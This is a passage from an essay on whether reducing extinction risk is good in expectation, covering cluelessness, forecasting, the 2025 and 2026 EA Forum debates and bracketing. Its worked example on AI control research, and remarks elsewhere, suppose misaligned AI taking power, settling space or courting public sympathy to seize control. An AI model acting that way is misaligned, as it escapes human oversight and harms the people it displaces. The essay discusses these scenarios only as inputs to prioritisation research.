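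Rozendal's verdict depends on how we divide our confidence between the total view and asymmetric views, which give suffering priority, and on how often global catastrophes end in extinction. The more often they leave survivors, the more of the benefit of preventing them comes from avoiding lasting damage to civilisation, which matters even to someone unsure whether survival itself is good.

In 2022, five people red-teamed Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion, meaning that they deliberately looked for weaknesses in it. They had little background in the subject and chose to argue against the conclusion before doing most of the research. Each then gave a probability that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. One said 85 per cent, one said 50, and one said 55 assuming classical utilitarianism is true. Another gave 95 per cent for reducing the risk of extinction from AI and 75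 per cent for reducing the risk from other causes.

The fifth gave only a 30 per cent chance that it would be good to press a button that lowers extinction risk and changes nothing else. He gave a 75 per cent chance that the work people actually do is good, mainly because he thought AI alignment would also reduce s-risks. He multiplied the 70 per cent chance that the button is bad by this 75 per cent to get a 52.5 per cent chance that preventing something like a large asteroid impact is bad while preventing an AI catastrophe is good. He noted that this ignores any correlation between the two, which is probably strong. If the real work is good whenever the button is, the figure falls to 75 − 30 = 45 per cent.

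None of the five put the real work below 50 per cent, although they had been looking for reasons against it. But five newcomers are a small sample, and their numbers are answers to several different questions.

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis responds to the uncertainty by suggesting that some resources move from extinction risks to "quality risks", which threaten how well individuals in the long-term future will live. He thinks promising work includes widening moral concern, research on digital minds and some kinds of AI safety. Under what he calls "cautious longtermism", humanity should make sure its future is worth living in before it spreads across the universe. He expects work on extinction risks and quality risks to overlap a good deal, and he wants much more research.

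### What ignorance about the sign would imply

Kruus considers the extreme case in which we know nothing about whether the long-run future would be good or bad, which he calls strong axiological cluelessness. In this case, for every possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia that is just as bad as the utopia is good. These futures cancel out, so survival has an expected long-run value of zero. The only clear benefit of preventing extinction is then that the people now alive don't die.

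He applies this to a plan modelled by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who supposed that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe this century by 1% of its level. If extinction would mean losing 10¹⁶ good life-years, the plan costs about 13 cents per life-year on their most favourable assumption about the risk. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, with 50 years left each, the loss is 4 × 10¹¹ life-years. *Axiological Cluelessness* then puts the price at about $32 per life-year, compared with $100 for the top global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

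That $32 is too low. The number of life-years has fallen by a factor of 25,000, so the price per life-year should rise by the same factor, to about $3,100. Kruus seems to have multiplied by 0.99, the fraction of the risk that remains, instead of 0.01, the fraction removed. With the correction, the plan is worse value than the charities on all six estimates he considers, whereas he found it better on one.

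He then supposes that we know a little, so that although futures range evenly from wholly good to wholly bad, we lean slightly towards the good ones. By his calculation, a 50.1 per cent probability that the future is good on balance is enough for the plan to beat the charities on four of the six estimates, and he concludes that the case for reducing extinction risk is quite robust. The same slip appears to affect this result. To beat the charities on four estimates, the plan needs an expected net benefit of about 31 per cent of the 10¹⁶ life-years. In his model the expected net benefit, as a fraction of the maximum, is the probability of a good future minus a half. That probability therefore has to be about 81 per cent, which makes the case much less robust than he thought.

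The larger the future population, the more a slight difference between the probabilities of a good and a bad future matters. If there would be 10¹⁸ future lives, and a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good, a 50.01 per cent probability of a good future gives survival an expected value equal to 2 × 10¹⁴ good lives. A probability of 49.99 per cent gives it a negative expected value of the same size.

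Kruus's model also assumes that bad futures are as bad as good ones are good. In the worked example, which doesn't make this assumption, a good future is five times as likely as a terrible one, but survival still has an expected value of −1 because the terrible future is worth −500.

### The March 2025 poll

The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on a related question from 17 to 23 March 2025. It asked users whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive (Tremlett 2025, *Discussion Thread*). Users could place their avatars on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement and attach a comment (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*). The wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image, with no count or average in the text. The comments are more useful than the vote, because a position on the line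 could mean several things.

Both optimists and pessimists about the future could vote to disagree. One voter thought the value of the future seemed positive, though not robustly so, and that improving it might be almost as tractable as reducing extinction risk. Another thought the far future would be bad on average, so reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. A third voter agreed with the statement, mostly because she doubted that anybody could do much to improve the futures in which we survive. A fourth wrote that he had no idea, which DiGiovanni called the most honest answer from an impartial altruistic perspective.

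A footnote also complicated the vote by defining "our" as all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a world where AI systems killed every human and survived might not count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted this definition, so he classed most work on AI risk as improving the futures in which "we" survive. He disagreed with the statement even though he thought AI risk deserved the most attention. Another voter ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly. Two people who wanted the same AI work funded could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

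In the week's expert discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), probabilities also varied widely with the definition of extinction. One participant put the chance of intelligent life going extinct this century at much less than 1 per cent, because they would count surviving AI systems as life. MacAskill gave a 1 to 5 per cent chance of passing a point after which technological intelligence never evolves on Earth again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, gave about a 90 per cent chance of misaligned AI wiping out the biosphere if nobody enforces such a pause, and he didn't think the AI would count as life that matters.

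The voters don't represent any wider group. They chose to take part, belong to a community that already gives extinction unusual attention, and voted publicly under their own avatars. They could also move their avatars after reading one another's arguments, so the votes weren't independent. jackva, a Forum user, questioned the exercise itself, arguing that few projects differ predictably in which of the two aims they serve. That is a fair complaint about much AI work, which could affect both whether humanity survives and how well things go afterwards, but it applies less to deflecting asteroids.

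## Allowing for considerations nobody has found yet

In the worked sum, we made four changes to the first estimate, all based on considerations that somebody had already found, and three of them reversed the sign. If other considerations remain undiscovered, they could reverse the sign of the last total too, however carefully we checked its inputs.

People have discovered new considerations before, which is good reason to expect more. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. These people would probably have overlooked the benefits of science, and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. More recently, warning people about dangerous AI seemed plainly useful, but the warnings may have encouraged some of those people to found the companies that now build it.

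Discoveries have also changed which beings seem to matter most in total. Altruists who started with human poverty later considered farmed animals, then wild animals, then everyone who might live in the future. This history suggests that there may well be another such discovery, but not that it will count against human survival.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no justified view on which of two actions has better total consequences. Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness.

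Holding a door for a stranger is a case of simple cluelessness. It delays him by a few seconds, which may change which child he later conceives, and that child's descendants could include a dictator or someone who stops one. But letting the door close could have the same effects, and we have no reason to think either choice is more likely to cause them. MacAskill responds that the chance of doing harm in this way cancels out the chance of doing more good than we expected, so we can judge the choice by the effects we can estimate.

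In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect systematic effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to Make-a-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Preventing malaria clearly does more good in the short run, but it may also change how fast a population grows, which could affect the economy, the number of farmed animals and the amount of wild habitat. Unlike the stranger's possible children, these effects don't mirror one another. Preventing extinction is also a complex case, since there are specific reasons to expect both great happiness and great suffering from survival.

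### When expected value is a range

Someone who can't weigh such reasons may sum them up with a range instead of a single number. Suppose she concludes that the value of survival minus the value of extinction is between −30 and +40. Each figure in the range depends on a different way of filling the gaps in her evidence, and she has no grounds for preferring one way to another. She then has no reason to favour either survival or extinction. To act on the midpoint, +5, she would have to give the two ends equal weight, and nothing in her evidence supports that.

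This differs from thinking that the two are equally good. If the difference were exactly 0, a side effect worth +1 would be enough to decide between them. Adding 1 to the range only moves it to −29 to +41, and even a side effect worth +25 moves it to −5 to +65, which still includes negative values.

A wide range doesn't always prevent a comparison. Suppose three ways of assigning probabilities seem reasonable, and they put H at 60, 0 and −50, and W at 50, −10 and −60, respectively. The ranges for H and W overlap almost completely, but survival is better by 10 on every assignment. This could happen if whatever would make a human future bad would also make a replacement's future bad.

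Under the maximality rule, we may choose an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), Mogensen argues that this plausible rule conflicts with many priorities that effective altruists have proposed, because the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. He concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that fits a longtermist perspective without understating the depth of our uncertainty.

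### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni traces much of this uncertainty to unawareness. We haven't conceived of some possible outcomes at all, and we conceive of others only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers worlds full of contented digital minds, worlds full of tortured ones and worlds with no sentient beings. Under ordinary uncertainty we can list the outcomes and ask how likely each one is, but here the list is incomplete and many of its entries are too vague to value.

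He set out the argument in a series of essays in 2025. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated it with three premises:

1. To justify preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we need to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we can't say whether that idealised self would rank the first action higher, lower or equal.
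3. Our understanding of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

So concern for total consequences doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. The argument doesn't undermine other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, and it doesn't assume that unknown effects are mostly bad. DiGiovanni says we are "probably" clueless about every pair of actions at present, but allows that far more evidence and better models could change this.

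The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which he supports partly by asking how we come to notice possibilities. People tend to find the ones that interest them or that their friends discuss, so those we know about may be unrepresentative. Splitting the future into finer categories doesn't remove the problem. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future already give 1,024 categories. Each needs a probability and a value, and each still covers very different worlds.

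### A worked example from AI safety

DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. He divides the long-term future into four outcomes and gives ranges for their values and for how the research would change their probabilities. He calls these ranges wild guesses. The table shows two cases that differ only in the value of a future under benevolent humans.

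| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, first case | Value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI settles space | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In both cases the research achieves its immediate aim of making an AI takeover less likely. But it does good overall only if a future under benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42, and he estimates that value at between 0.2 and 2. The low end is there because humans might reflect or cooperate less than the AI systems they kept from power.

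The research could also raise the chance of a takeover instead of lowering it, perhaps because companies with control measures become careless about alignment. In a second pair of cases, the net effect is +0.0005 if the research lowers that chance by half a percentage point and −0.0045 if it raises it by the same amount. In a third pair, the chance of a takeover falls by 0.2 percentage points in both cases. The effect is +0.0010 if benevolent humans gain all of that probability, but −0.0003 if they gain only 0.04 points and the rest goes to other outcomes, such as a devastating war.

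The calculation shows that the sign can depend on inputs nobody knows well, but not that the ranges chosen for those inputs are right. Someone who put the value of a benevolent human future between 1.5 and 2 would get a positive result throughout the first pair. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the reasonable range is very wide. They don't think any reasonable assignment of probabilities implies that work on AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks this understates how such work could backfire. He grants that the ends of his ranges are somewhat arbitrary too, but thinks choosing a single number adds another arbitrary step.

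### Whether unknown effects cancel out

The simplest reply applies MacAskill's treatment of births to everything we haven't thought of. If we don't know which way the unknown considerations point, we should expect them to add nothing on balance, and we should act on the ones we know.

DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which way undiscovered considerations point differs from having equal reasons on both sides. Suppose we favour campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, then realise that the campaign could help misaligned AI systems win public sympathy and take power. Perhaps we should now expect more undiscovered downsides, because we had missed this one, or fewer, because we have now found it. We can no longer rely on any symmetry we had assumed between unknown considerations for and against the campaign, and we don't know how far to adjust.

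Robi Rahman objected in the comments that if discoveries show which way our estimates err, we can correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and its overall direction is ambiguous.

His point about discoveries doesn't by itself rule out an estimate of zero now. Before a fair coin toss that wins or loses us £10, our expected gain is zero, even though either result will change that estimate. But we have a positive reason to treat the two sides of a coin alike. For unknown effects on the far future, he needs only the weaker claim that our evidence doesn't make zero a better estimate than −5 or +5. That claim seems right for systematic effects, such as those of bringing AI sooner, but wrong for the stranger at the door.

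### Whether rationality requires an answer

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, argues that we must turn our uncertainty into a decision because we have to choose something in the end. That is true, but having to choose doesn't by itself give us a reason to prefer one option over another.

A more technical argument is that people who can't compare their options will accept sure losses. Suppose someone can't compare A with B, even when £1 is added to A. She owns A plus £1. She swaps it for B, then swaps B for A alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost £1 for nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump, and DiGiovanni cites Johan Gustafsson's (2022) version of it.

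She can also miss a sure gain. In reply to DiGiovanni, Vasco Grilo cites Adam Elga's case for precise probabilities. Elga imagines two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone whose probability for the claim is the whole range from 10 to 80 per cent may refuse each bet, because its expected value ranges from negative to positive. But if she accepted both, she would gain $5 whether or not the claim was true.

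The reply is that she can look at the whole sequence. She can refuse the second swap because she remembers giving up the extra pound, and she can accept both bets because together they guarantee a gain. To rule this out, the money-pump argument needs the assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on how the person got there. DiGiovanni finds that assumption much less plausible than his first premise. Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't show which option to prefer, because someone who always preferred extinction would be as safe from the pump as someone who always preferred survival.

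Lewis defends precise probabilities because he thinks people who use them make better decisions. He also treats complex cluelessness as a sign that our credences are fragile, meaning that further thought could easily change them. Someone might think survival is 55 per cent likely to be good, and that a year of study is equally likely to move this estimate to 20 or 90 per cent. Her estimate is fragile, but she can still use it today. DiGiovanni replies that we already need precise weights for the situations in which people might use a method to say that its decisions are better on average. This answers the claim that precision is required in principle, but it is less persuasive against someone who has seen precise forecasters outperform vague ones, at least on the kinds of question they were forecasting.

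Another argument against incomparability appeals to deference, the idea that if we know what a better-informed version of ourselves would judge, we should judge the same. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds A and which holds B, and somebody adds £1 to the right-hand box. Before opening them, we should apparently prefer the right-hand box, because it offers the same chances of A and B plus a pound. But if we can't compare A with B, we know that we would have no preference after looking inside, whichever way the coin had landed. People who can compare everything never face this conflict. DiGiovanni cites Caspar Hare (2010) and Tarsney and co-authors (2025) for the objection that incomparability violates very plausible principles of this kind.

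He answers that these principles don't show which action has the better expected consequences, so they can't justify preferring either. He also acknowledges that his original series didn't address them directly. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) notes that his first premise is about the verdict a better-informed evaluator would reach, and that it lets us reach that verdict indirectly. This makes it harder for him to set deference aside. If the principles are correct, he may have to give up one of his premises, even though we still wouldn't know whether survival is better than extinction.

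### Rules of thumb and obvious cases

Thorstad and Mogensen have suggested using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to compare actions instead of estimating all their consequences. "Prevent irreversible disasters" would be one. Tomasik makes the related point that an altruist in 1800 couldn't have foreseen the modern world but could have guessed that peace and careful reflection would help. Those aims still look good in hindsight.

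DiGiovanni answers that we need some reason to think a rule tracks total consequences. The success of peace over two centuries on Earth is weak evidence about its effects on a civilisation spread across galaxies. He responds similarly to the argument that simple, direct effects deserve more trust because long chains of reasoning usually fail at some step. Each long chain may be improbable, but there can be very many.

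For example, suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of a direct benefit worth 10, so its expected direct benefit is 9. It also has a thousand possible indirect effects, each with a 1 per cent chance and a size of 10. If 550 of them are bad and 450 are good, their combined expected value is −10, which outweighs the direct benefit. We would have to know the share of bad effects to within a few percentage points to tell whether the action does net good.

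The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that some actions are obviously better for the world than others, so any argument that implies otherwise must have a false premise. DiGiovanni replies that we can't perceive an action's total consequences directly. Our verdict depends on beliefs about a very complex set of outcomes, and feeling strongly about the verdict doesn't make those beliefs more reliable.

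In some contrived cases, the right choice does seem clear. If pressing a button would end all unwanted suffering forever and change nothing else, an impartial altruist should press it. So the third premise can't hold for every imaginable choice, and DiGiovanni means it to apply only to choices that people actually face. We can make the case more realistic by replacing the button with a treaty that might fail, then a campaign for the treaty, then a donation to the campaign. Each step adds new ways to backfire. A treaty might reassure governments so much that they neglect other dangers, and a campaign might alarm a rival into building more weapons. It is hard to find the step at which a justified preference becomes arbitrary, and just as hard to show that every real choice is past that step.

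### New objections from 2026

The Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on the argument from 17 to 23 August 2026, and *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the essays selected for publication. An accompanying competition attracted 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, awarded several prizes but withheld a special one of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. That is only modest evidence of the argument's strength, since DiGiovanni wrote it and Clifton helped develop it.

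Elliott Thornley won first place with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He accepts ranges of expected value for the sake of argument and uses an example with three projects and two reasonable assignments of probabilities to show that such ranges can still justify some preferences.

| Project | Expected value, first assignment | Expected value, second assignment |
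|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 |
| C | 40 | 40 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 50 | 50 |

Neither A nor B beats C on both assignments, so comparing the projects two at a time gives no reason to reject C. But the coin toss beats C on both, so we are justified in preferring the toss to C, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion. Thornley's rule is to reject options like C, which no assignment ranks best, and to choose one that some assignment ranks above all others.

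Clifton found the argument neat but wasn't persuaded to act on it. Aldred and Tremlett report that he thinks being best on one assignment is very weak support for an action, since the same action may be terrible on another. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one assignment but far worse on another than leaving to campaign for a pause. The rule is also hard to apply. Thornley proposed detecting options like C by comparing an action with close variants on either side of it, but in a later comment he appears to concede that this test doesn't work. Thornley's objection therefore does more to weaken the claim that no preference is ever justified than to help anyone decide about extinction.

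Magnus Vinding criticises the maximality rule in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. If 999 reasonable assignments favour survival and one opposes it, the rule gives the same verdict as if they were evenly split. Vinding proposes that preferences come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If H lies between −10 and +50 and W between −10 and +20, the midpoints are 20 and 5 and the half-widths are 30 and 15, so the degree of preference for survival is 15/45, or about 0.33.

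The formula uses information that the maximality rule discards, but its result depends on where the ranges end. If the bottom of H is −70 instead of −10, its midpoint falls to −10, its half-width rises to 60 and the degree becomes −15/75, or −0.2, so the preference now favours extinction. Clifton objected more generally that the boundaries are too fuzzy for us to say even to what degree one action is preferable. A commenter on the essay also doubted that the set of reasonable assignments contains anything meaningful beyond what all of them agree on.

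The third prizewinning essay defends a form of bracketing, which means basing decisions only on the consequences we aren't clueless about. Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* considers a blunter response, that we lose nothing by assuming the argument is wrong, because if it is right we have no good reason to choose anything. Crisford grants that DiGiovanni's answer is convincing, at least at first sight. If honesty or compassion can guide us when total consequences can't, ignoring the argument could lead us to choose worse by our own standards.

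### What judgement can track

Even someone who rejects the argument has to make judgements that no rule settles. They have to put a value on coarse categories, such as whether "benevolent humans settle space" is worth 0.2 or 2, and their choice depends on which versions of that future come to mind and how typical those seem. They also have to weigh conflicting evidence, such as a long record of moral progress against the growth of factory farming.

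Lewis thinks such judgement needs to be only slightly better than chance. Suppose survival is worth either +100 or −100 compared with extinction, and we guess correctly 51 per cent of the time. Following our guess then gains 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100, or 2, on average. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that the figure is 51 and not 49. Our intuitions about the far future may partly reflect the truth, but they may also reflect which possibilities are vivid, familiar or popular among our friends. He would weigh an intuition as one more piece of evidence, not use it as a tiebreaker. If it adds 2 to a range of −30 to +40, the range becomes −28 to +42, which still includes zero.

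The best evidence for trusting judgement comes from forecasting research. Skilled forecasters predict wars and elections better than chance, often without a detailed model and even though each year's politics is partly new. Even small differences between their probabilities are informative. So people can judge complex evidence well without being able to fully explain how, and complexity alone doesn't make a best guess worthless.

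But forecasters learn by checking their predictions against results, which they can't do for the far future. Next year's election also depends on parties, voters and economies much like last year's, whereas superintelligent machines and minds that copy themselves have no precedent. Even in politics, the accuracy Tetlock measured faded for events more than a few years away.

Forecasting skill also helps with only one part of the problem, which is estimating probabilities. Even if a perfect forecaster confirmed every change in probability in the first pair of AI control cases, we still would not know whether the research did good, because a future under benevolent humans might be worth more or less than 1.42. That depends on which futures the category includes and how we value them, and a good record of predicting elections is not evidence that someone can judge either.

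The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions have the same gaps. We can't list everything that might follow from eating a sandwich, but we aren't clueless about whether to eat it. DiGiovanni accepts that everyday decisions differ only in degree. We understand sandwiches well and have eaten many, so no reasonable way of filling the gaps changes the decision. He thinks cluelessness begins when the comparison becomes sensitive to arbitrary choices about the details. This is a principled limit, but deciding which choices are arbitrary takes judgement, and people who trust their best guesses will consider fewer choices arbitrary than he does.

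Research could narrow part of this dispute. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often discoveries have overturned earlier conclusions, to see which methods stay reliable where such reversals are more common. Finding methods that do would strengthen the case for trusting best guesses about what will happen, though not about how good or bad it would be.

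## Deciding what to work on

People have to choose careers and charities before that research is done. Someone who has compared H and W has five main options, and can divide time and money among them.

### Keep reducing extinction risk

Someone who counts happiness and suffering about equally, expects future agents to pursue more good than bad, and trusts a best guess despite wide uncertainty will probably want to keep working to prevent extinction. Many people who care mainly about those alive now probably will too. Preventing extinction is also an unusually concrete aim. *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (Davidmanheim, 2025) argues that we know the most plausible sources of existential risk and have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not creating the dangers ourselves.

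However, the futures we save may be worse than average. *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and its future would achieve 19 per cent of the best feasible value. A badly run world has a 38 per cent risk, and its future would achieve 1 per cent. The average future is therefore worth 10 per cent. But if our work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that we live in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future we saved is 1.9 per cent (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19).

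The futures we save can also have negative value on average, even when the average future is good. If the badly run world's future were worth −3 per cent, the average future would still be worth +8 per cent, but the futures we saved would be worth −1.9 per cent on average. MacAskill raises this possibility in a footnote, because worlds with high existential risk may also have a high risk of threats and astronomical suffering.

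### Improve the futures in which humanity survives

In his talk on crucial considerations, Bostrom suggested a rule called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He called it a rule of thumb at best and said it could fail if smaller but lasting changes to the future are possible.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that such changes are possible and that Maxipok can therefore recommend harmful actions. Suppose small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but also make humanity less diverse and free, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, but Maxipok still favours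 the government because it removes the risk of extinction.

The rule would be safe to follow if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to one very high value, because then only moving between the two groups would matter much. Forethought calls the claim that futures divide this way Dichotomy, and considers three arguments for it.

- **Convergence.** Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might eventually approach the best one. But a dictator who never dies might learn what is good and not care, or take care never to learn it.
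- **A ceiling on value.** If a happy civilisation on Earth is already close to the ceiling, most decent futures are about equally good. But badness probably has no such limit, so even a minuscule chance of suffering across all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach would make survival bad in expectation.
- **Extreme differences between uses of resources.** If the best use of resources is a thousand times as good as ordinary uses, any future that misses it is nearly worthless by comparison. There is a little evidence for this. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Forethought remains agnostic.

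Even if the third argument is right, different groups may control different parts of space and use them differently. The value of the future could then fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much each group controls.

One could also defend Maxipok by claiming that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. But if the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, we should only try to ensure that some civilisation descended from ours survives. This wouldn't justify preventing an AI takeover, because the AI systems would count as such a civilisation. Forethought also thinks that the lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as human extinction.

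In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates "surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, from "flourishing", the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two. His illustrative figures are an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best feasible future's value. The table compares the effects of raising each by ten percentage points. Its last column adds a case MacAskill leaves out, in which the future would be bad.

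| Change | Expected value if flourishing starts at +10% | Expected value if it starts at −10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | −8% |
| Raise survival from 80% to 90% | 9% | −9% |
| Raise flourishing by 10 points | 16% | 0% |

Raising flourishing gains 8 points in both cases, whereas raising survival gains 1 point in the first and loses 1 in the second. So raising flourishing suits both people who can't tell whether survival is good and optimists who expect humanity to miss most of what it could achieve. Ways to do this include treaties that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and rules that prevent any one company or country from controlling advanced AI.

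### Whether lasting improvements are possible

Ten points of flourishing may be much harder to gain than ten points of survival. On these figures, working on either is equally valuable if the effort that would add ten points to survival would add only 1.25 points to flourishing.

Davidmanheim expects flourishing to be far harder to improve. He argues that societies are too complex for anyone to steer over centuries with even moderate confidence, and that most attempts would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others. He also thinks there is very little evidence about what works, except for avoiding extinction.

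One commenter on his post listed deliberate reforms that lasted, such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women, though campaigners achieved these by changing laws in their own time. Another argued that powerful AI systems with stable goals could carry our choices into the far future. Davidmanheim answered that giving AI systems the right goals is already the job of AI alignment, which most people would class as preventing existential risk. A third commenter made a similar point against him, that alignment work is equally tractable whichever category it is put in.

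The objection also weakens the case for survival, because if we can't tell which changes would make the future better or worse, we can be less confident that the future we are saving is good. To judge that, we need some view of what future agents will do, and we may be able to influence some of the things that shape their behaviour.

MacAskill considers tractability the weakest part of his case. People who want to use AI systems freely may resist giving them rights, and rules for space need international agreement. New fields also take years to build, and superintelligence may arrive first. But work on AI takeover looked hopelessly speculative a decade ago, and now dozens of organisations do it. He guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these roughly cancel. He puts the scale of the flourishing problem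 at about 100 times that of survival. Multiplying these guesses would favour flourishing by about a hundred to one, but he concludes only that the two are at least comparable in priority. That caution seems right, since nobody has measured how tractable the work is.

### Reduce s-risks directly

People with suffering-focused views will usually prefer to work on preventing the worst futures. Others may too, if they think those futures could be many times as bad as the best future is good. MacAskill counts this work as part of flourishing and says it might be the top priority, depending on one's values and how tractable it is.

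In his formula, a 1 per cent chance of a future ten times as bad as the best future is good lowers flourishing by 10 points. Halving that chance, with a future worth nothing in its place, raises flourishing by 5 points. At an 80 per cent chance of survival, this adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to the total, four times the gain from raising survival from 80 to 90 per cent. But if the worst future is only as bad as the best is good, halving its probability adds 0.4 points.

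This work is also the hardest to check, because nobody will see the torture that good AI design prevents. Someone who helps prevent a pandemic may at least see an outbreak end. Publicising ways to create suffering might give ideas to people who want to make threats, though researchers can reduce that danger by choosing carefully what to publish.

### Build knowledge, cooperation and the capacity to deliberate

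If none of these options seems secure, we can try to put ourselves or our successors in a better position to choose. Bostrom ended his talk by tentatively recommending that we avoid acting hastily, especially in ways that nobody can undo, and do more research to find missing considerations. We should also change our estimates less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, because another may soon support the opposite conclusion. Someone whose altruistic conclusions keep reversing could meanwhile give more weight to nearer and more ordinary aims.

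To guide practical work, Bostrom looked for "signposts", aims that are easy to recognise and probably good. Maximising expected value is a poor signpost because we can't easily tell which projects do it. Maximising the number of people in a lecture room is easy to recognise, but it is also a poor signpost because we don't know whether it is good. He tentatively favoured peace and international cooperation, better methods for controlling AI, and slower progress in computer hardware, which would leave more time to prepare.

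MacAskill has a similar aim, which he calls "viatopia", a society that has not yet chosen its final form but can steer towards a near-best future. There, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection.

The main objection is that bad rulers could use these capacities too. Better forecasting helps a dictator anticipate protests, and better coordination helps dictators protect one another. Suppose a civilisation has a 60 per cent chance of using its powers well, worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance of using them badly, worth −20. The expected value is 6 − 8 = −2. Doubling its powers doubles both values, which makes the expected value −4. Raising the chance of good use to 70 per cent instead makes it 7 − 6 = +1.

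Bostrom partly anticipates this, since he advises focusing less on a civilisation's powers and more on how it tends to use them. He admits that this advice is vague and that a further crucial consideration could overturn it. It still gives a reason to favour, for example, public debate about the treatment of digital minds over general improvements in planning.

### Set aside the effects we are clueless about

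Someone persuaded by the unawareness argument may doubt all four options. In announcing the 2026 competition for critiques of cluelessness, Tremlett asked whether work on survival and work on better futures might both lack justification.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) works out the details of bracketing, in which we base our decisions only on the effects we aren't clueless about. It applies bracketing to the earlier choice between malaria nets and a sick child's wish.

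| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| A wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30 per cent if we grant the wish, but anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent if we buy nets, because saving lives may increase the population. The expected total is then 6 for the wish and anywhere from −60 to 15 for the nets, so we can't say which is better overall. But we know that nets are better for the two children taken together, by 10 to 1, so under bracketing we should buy the nets.

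Bracketing has two versions. In the bottom-up version, we set aside each individual for whom we can't tell which option is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a later essay, notes that this gives the intended answer for the two charities. But the method can go badly wrong. Suppose a plan benefits Ann by 10 units and harms Bob by 5 if it rains, benefits Bob by 10 and harms Ann by 5 if it doesn't, and harms Carl by 1 either way. The plan does 4 units of net good whatever the weather. But if we have no idea whether it will rain, we set aside Ann and Bob and reject the plan because it harms Carl.

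Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version. We look for the largest groups for whom we can tell which option is better in total, and choose an option if it is better for every such group. Ann, Bob and Carl together form one of these groups, so we accept the plan.

Bracketing tends to favour near-term causes, since we are most often clueless about the far future. Defenders of long-term work can reply that some future states, such as extinction, are permanent and fairly easy to judge. Kollin and colleagues answer that we may still not know how our actions affect the chance of those states. Drawing on the philosopher Simon Friederich, they point out that reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and that research on new pathogens could help someone build a weapon.

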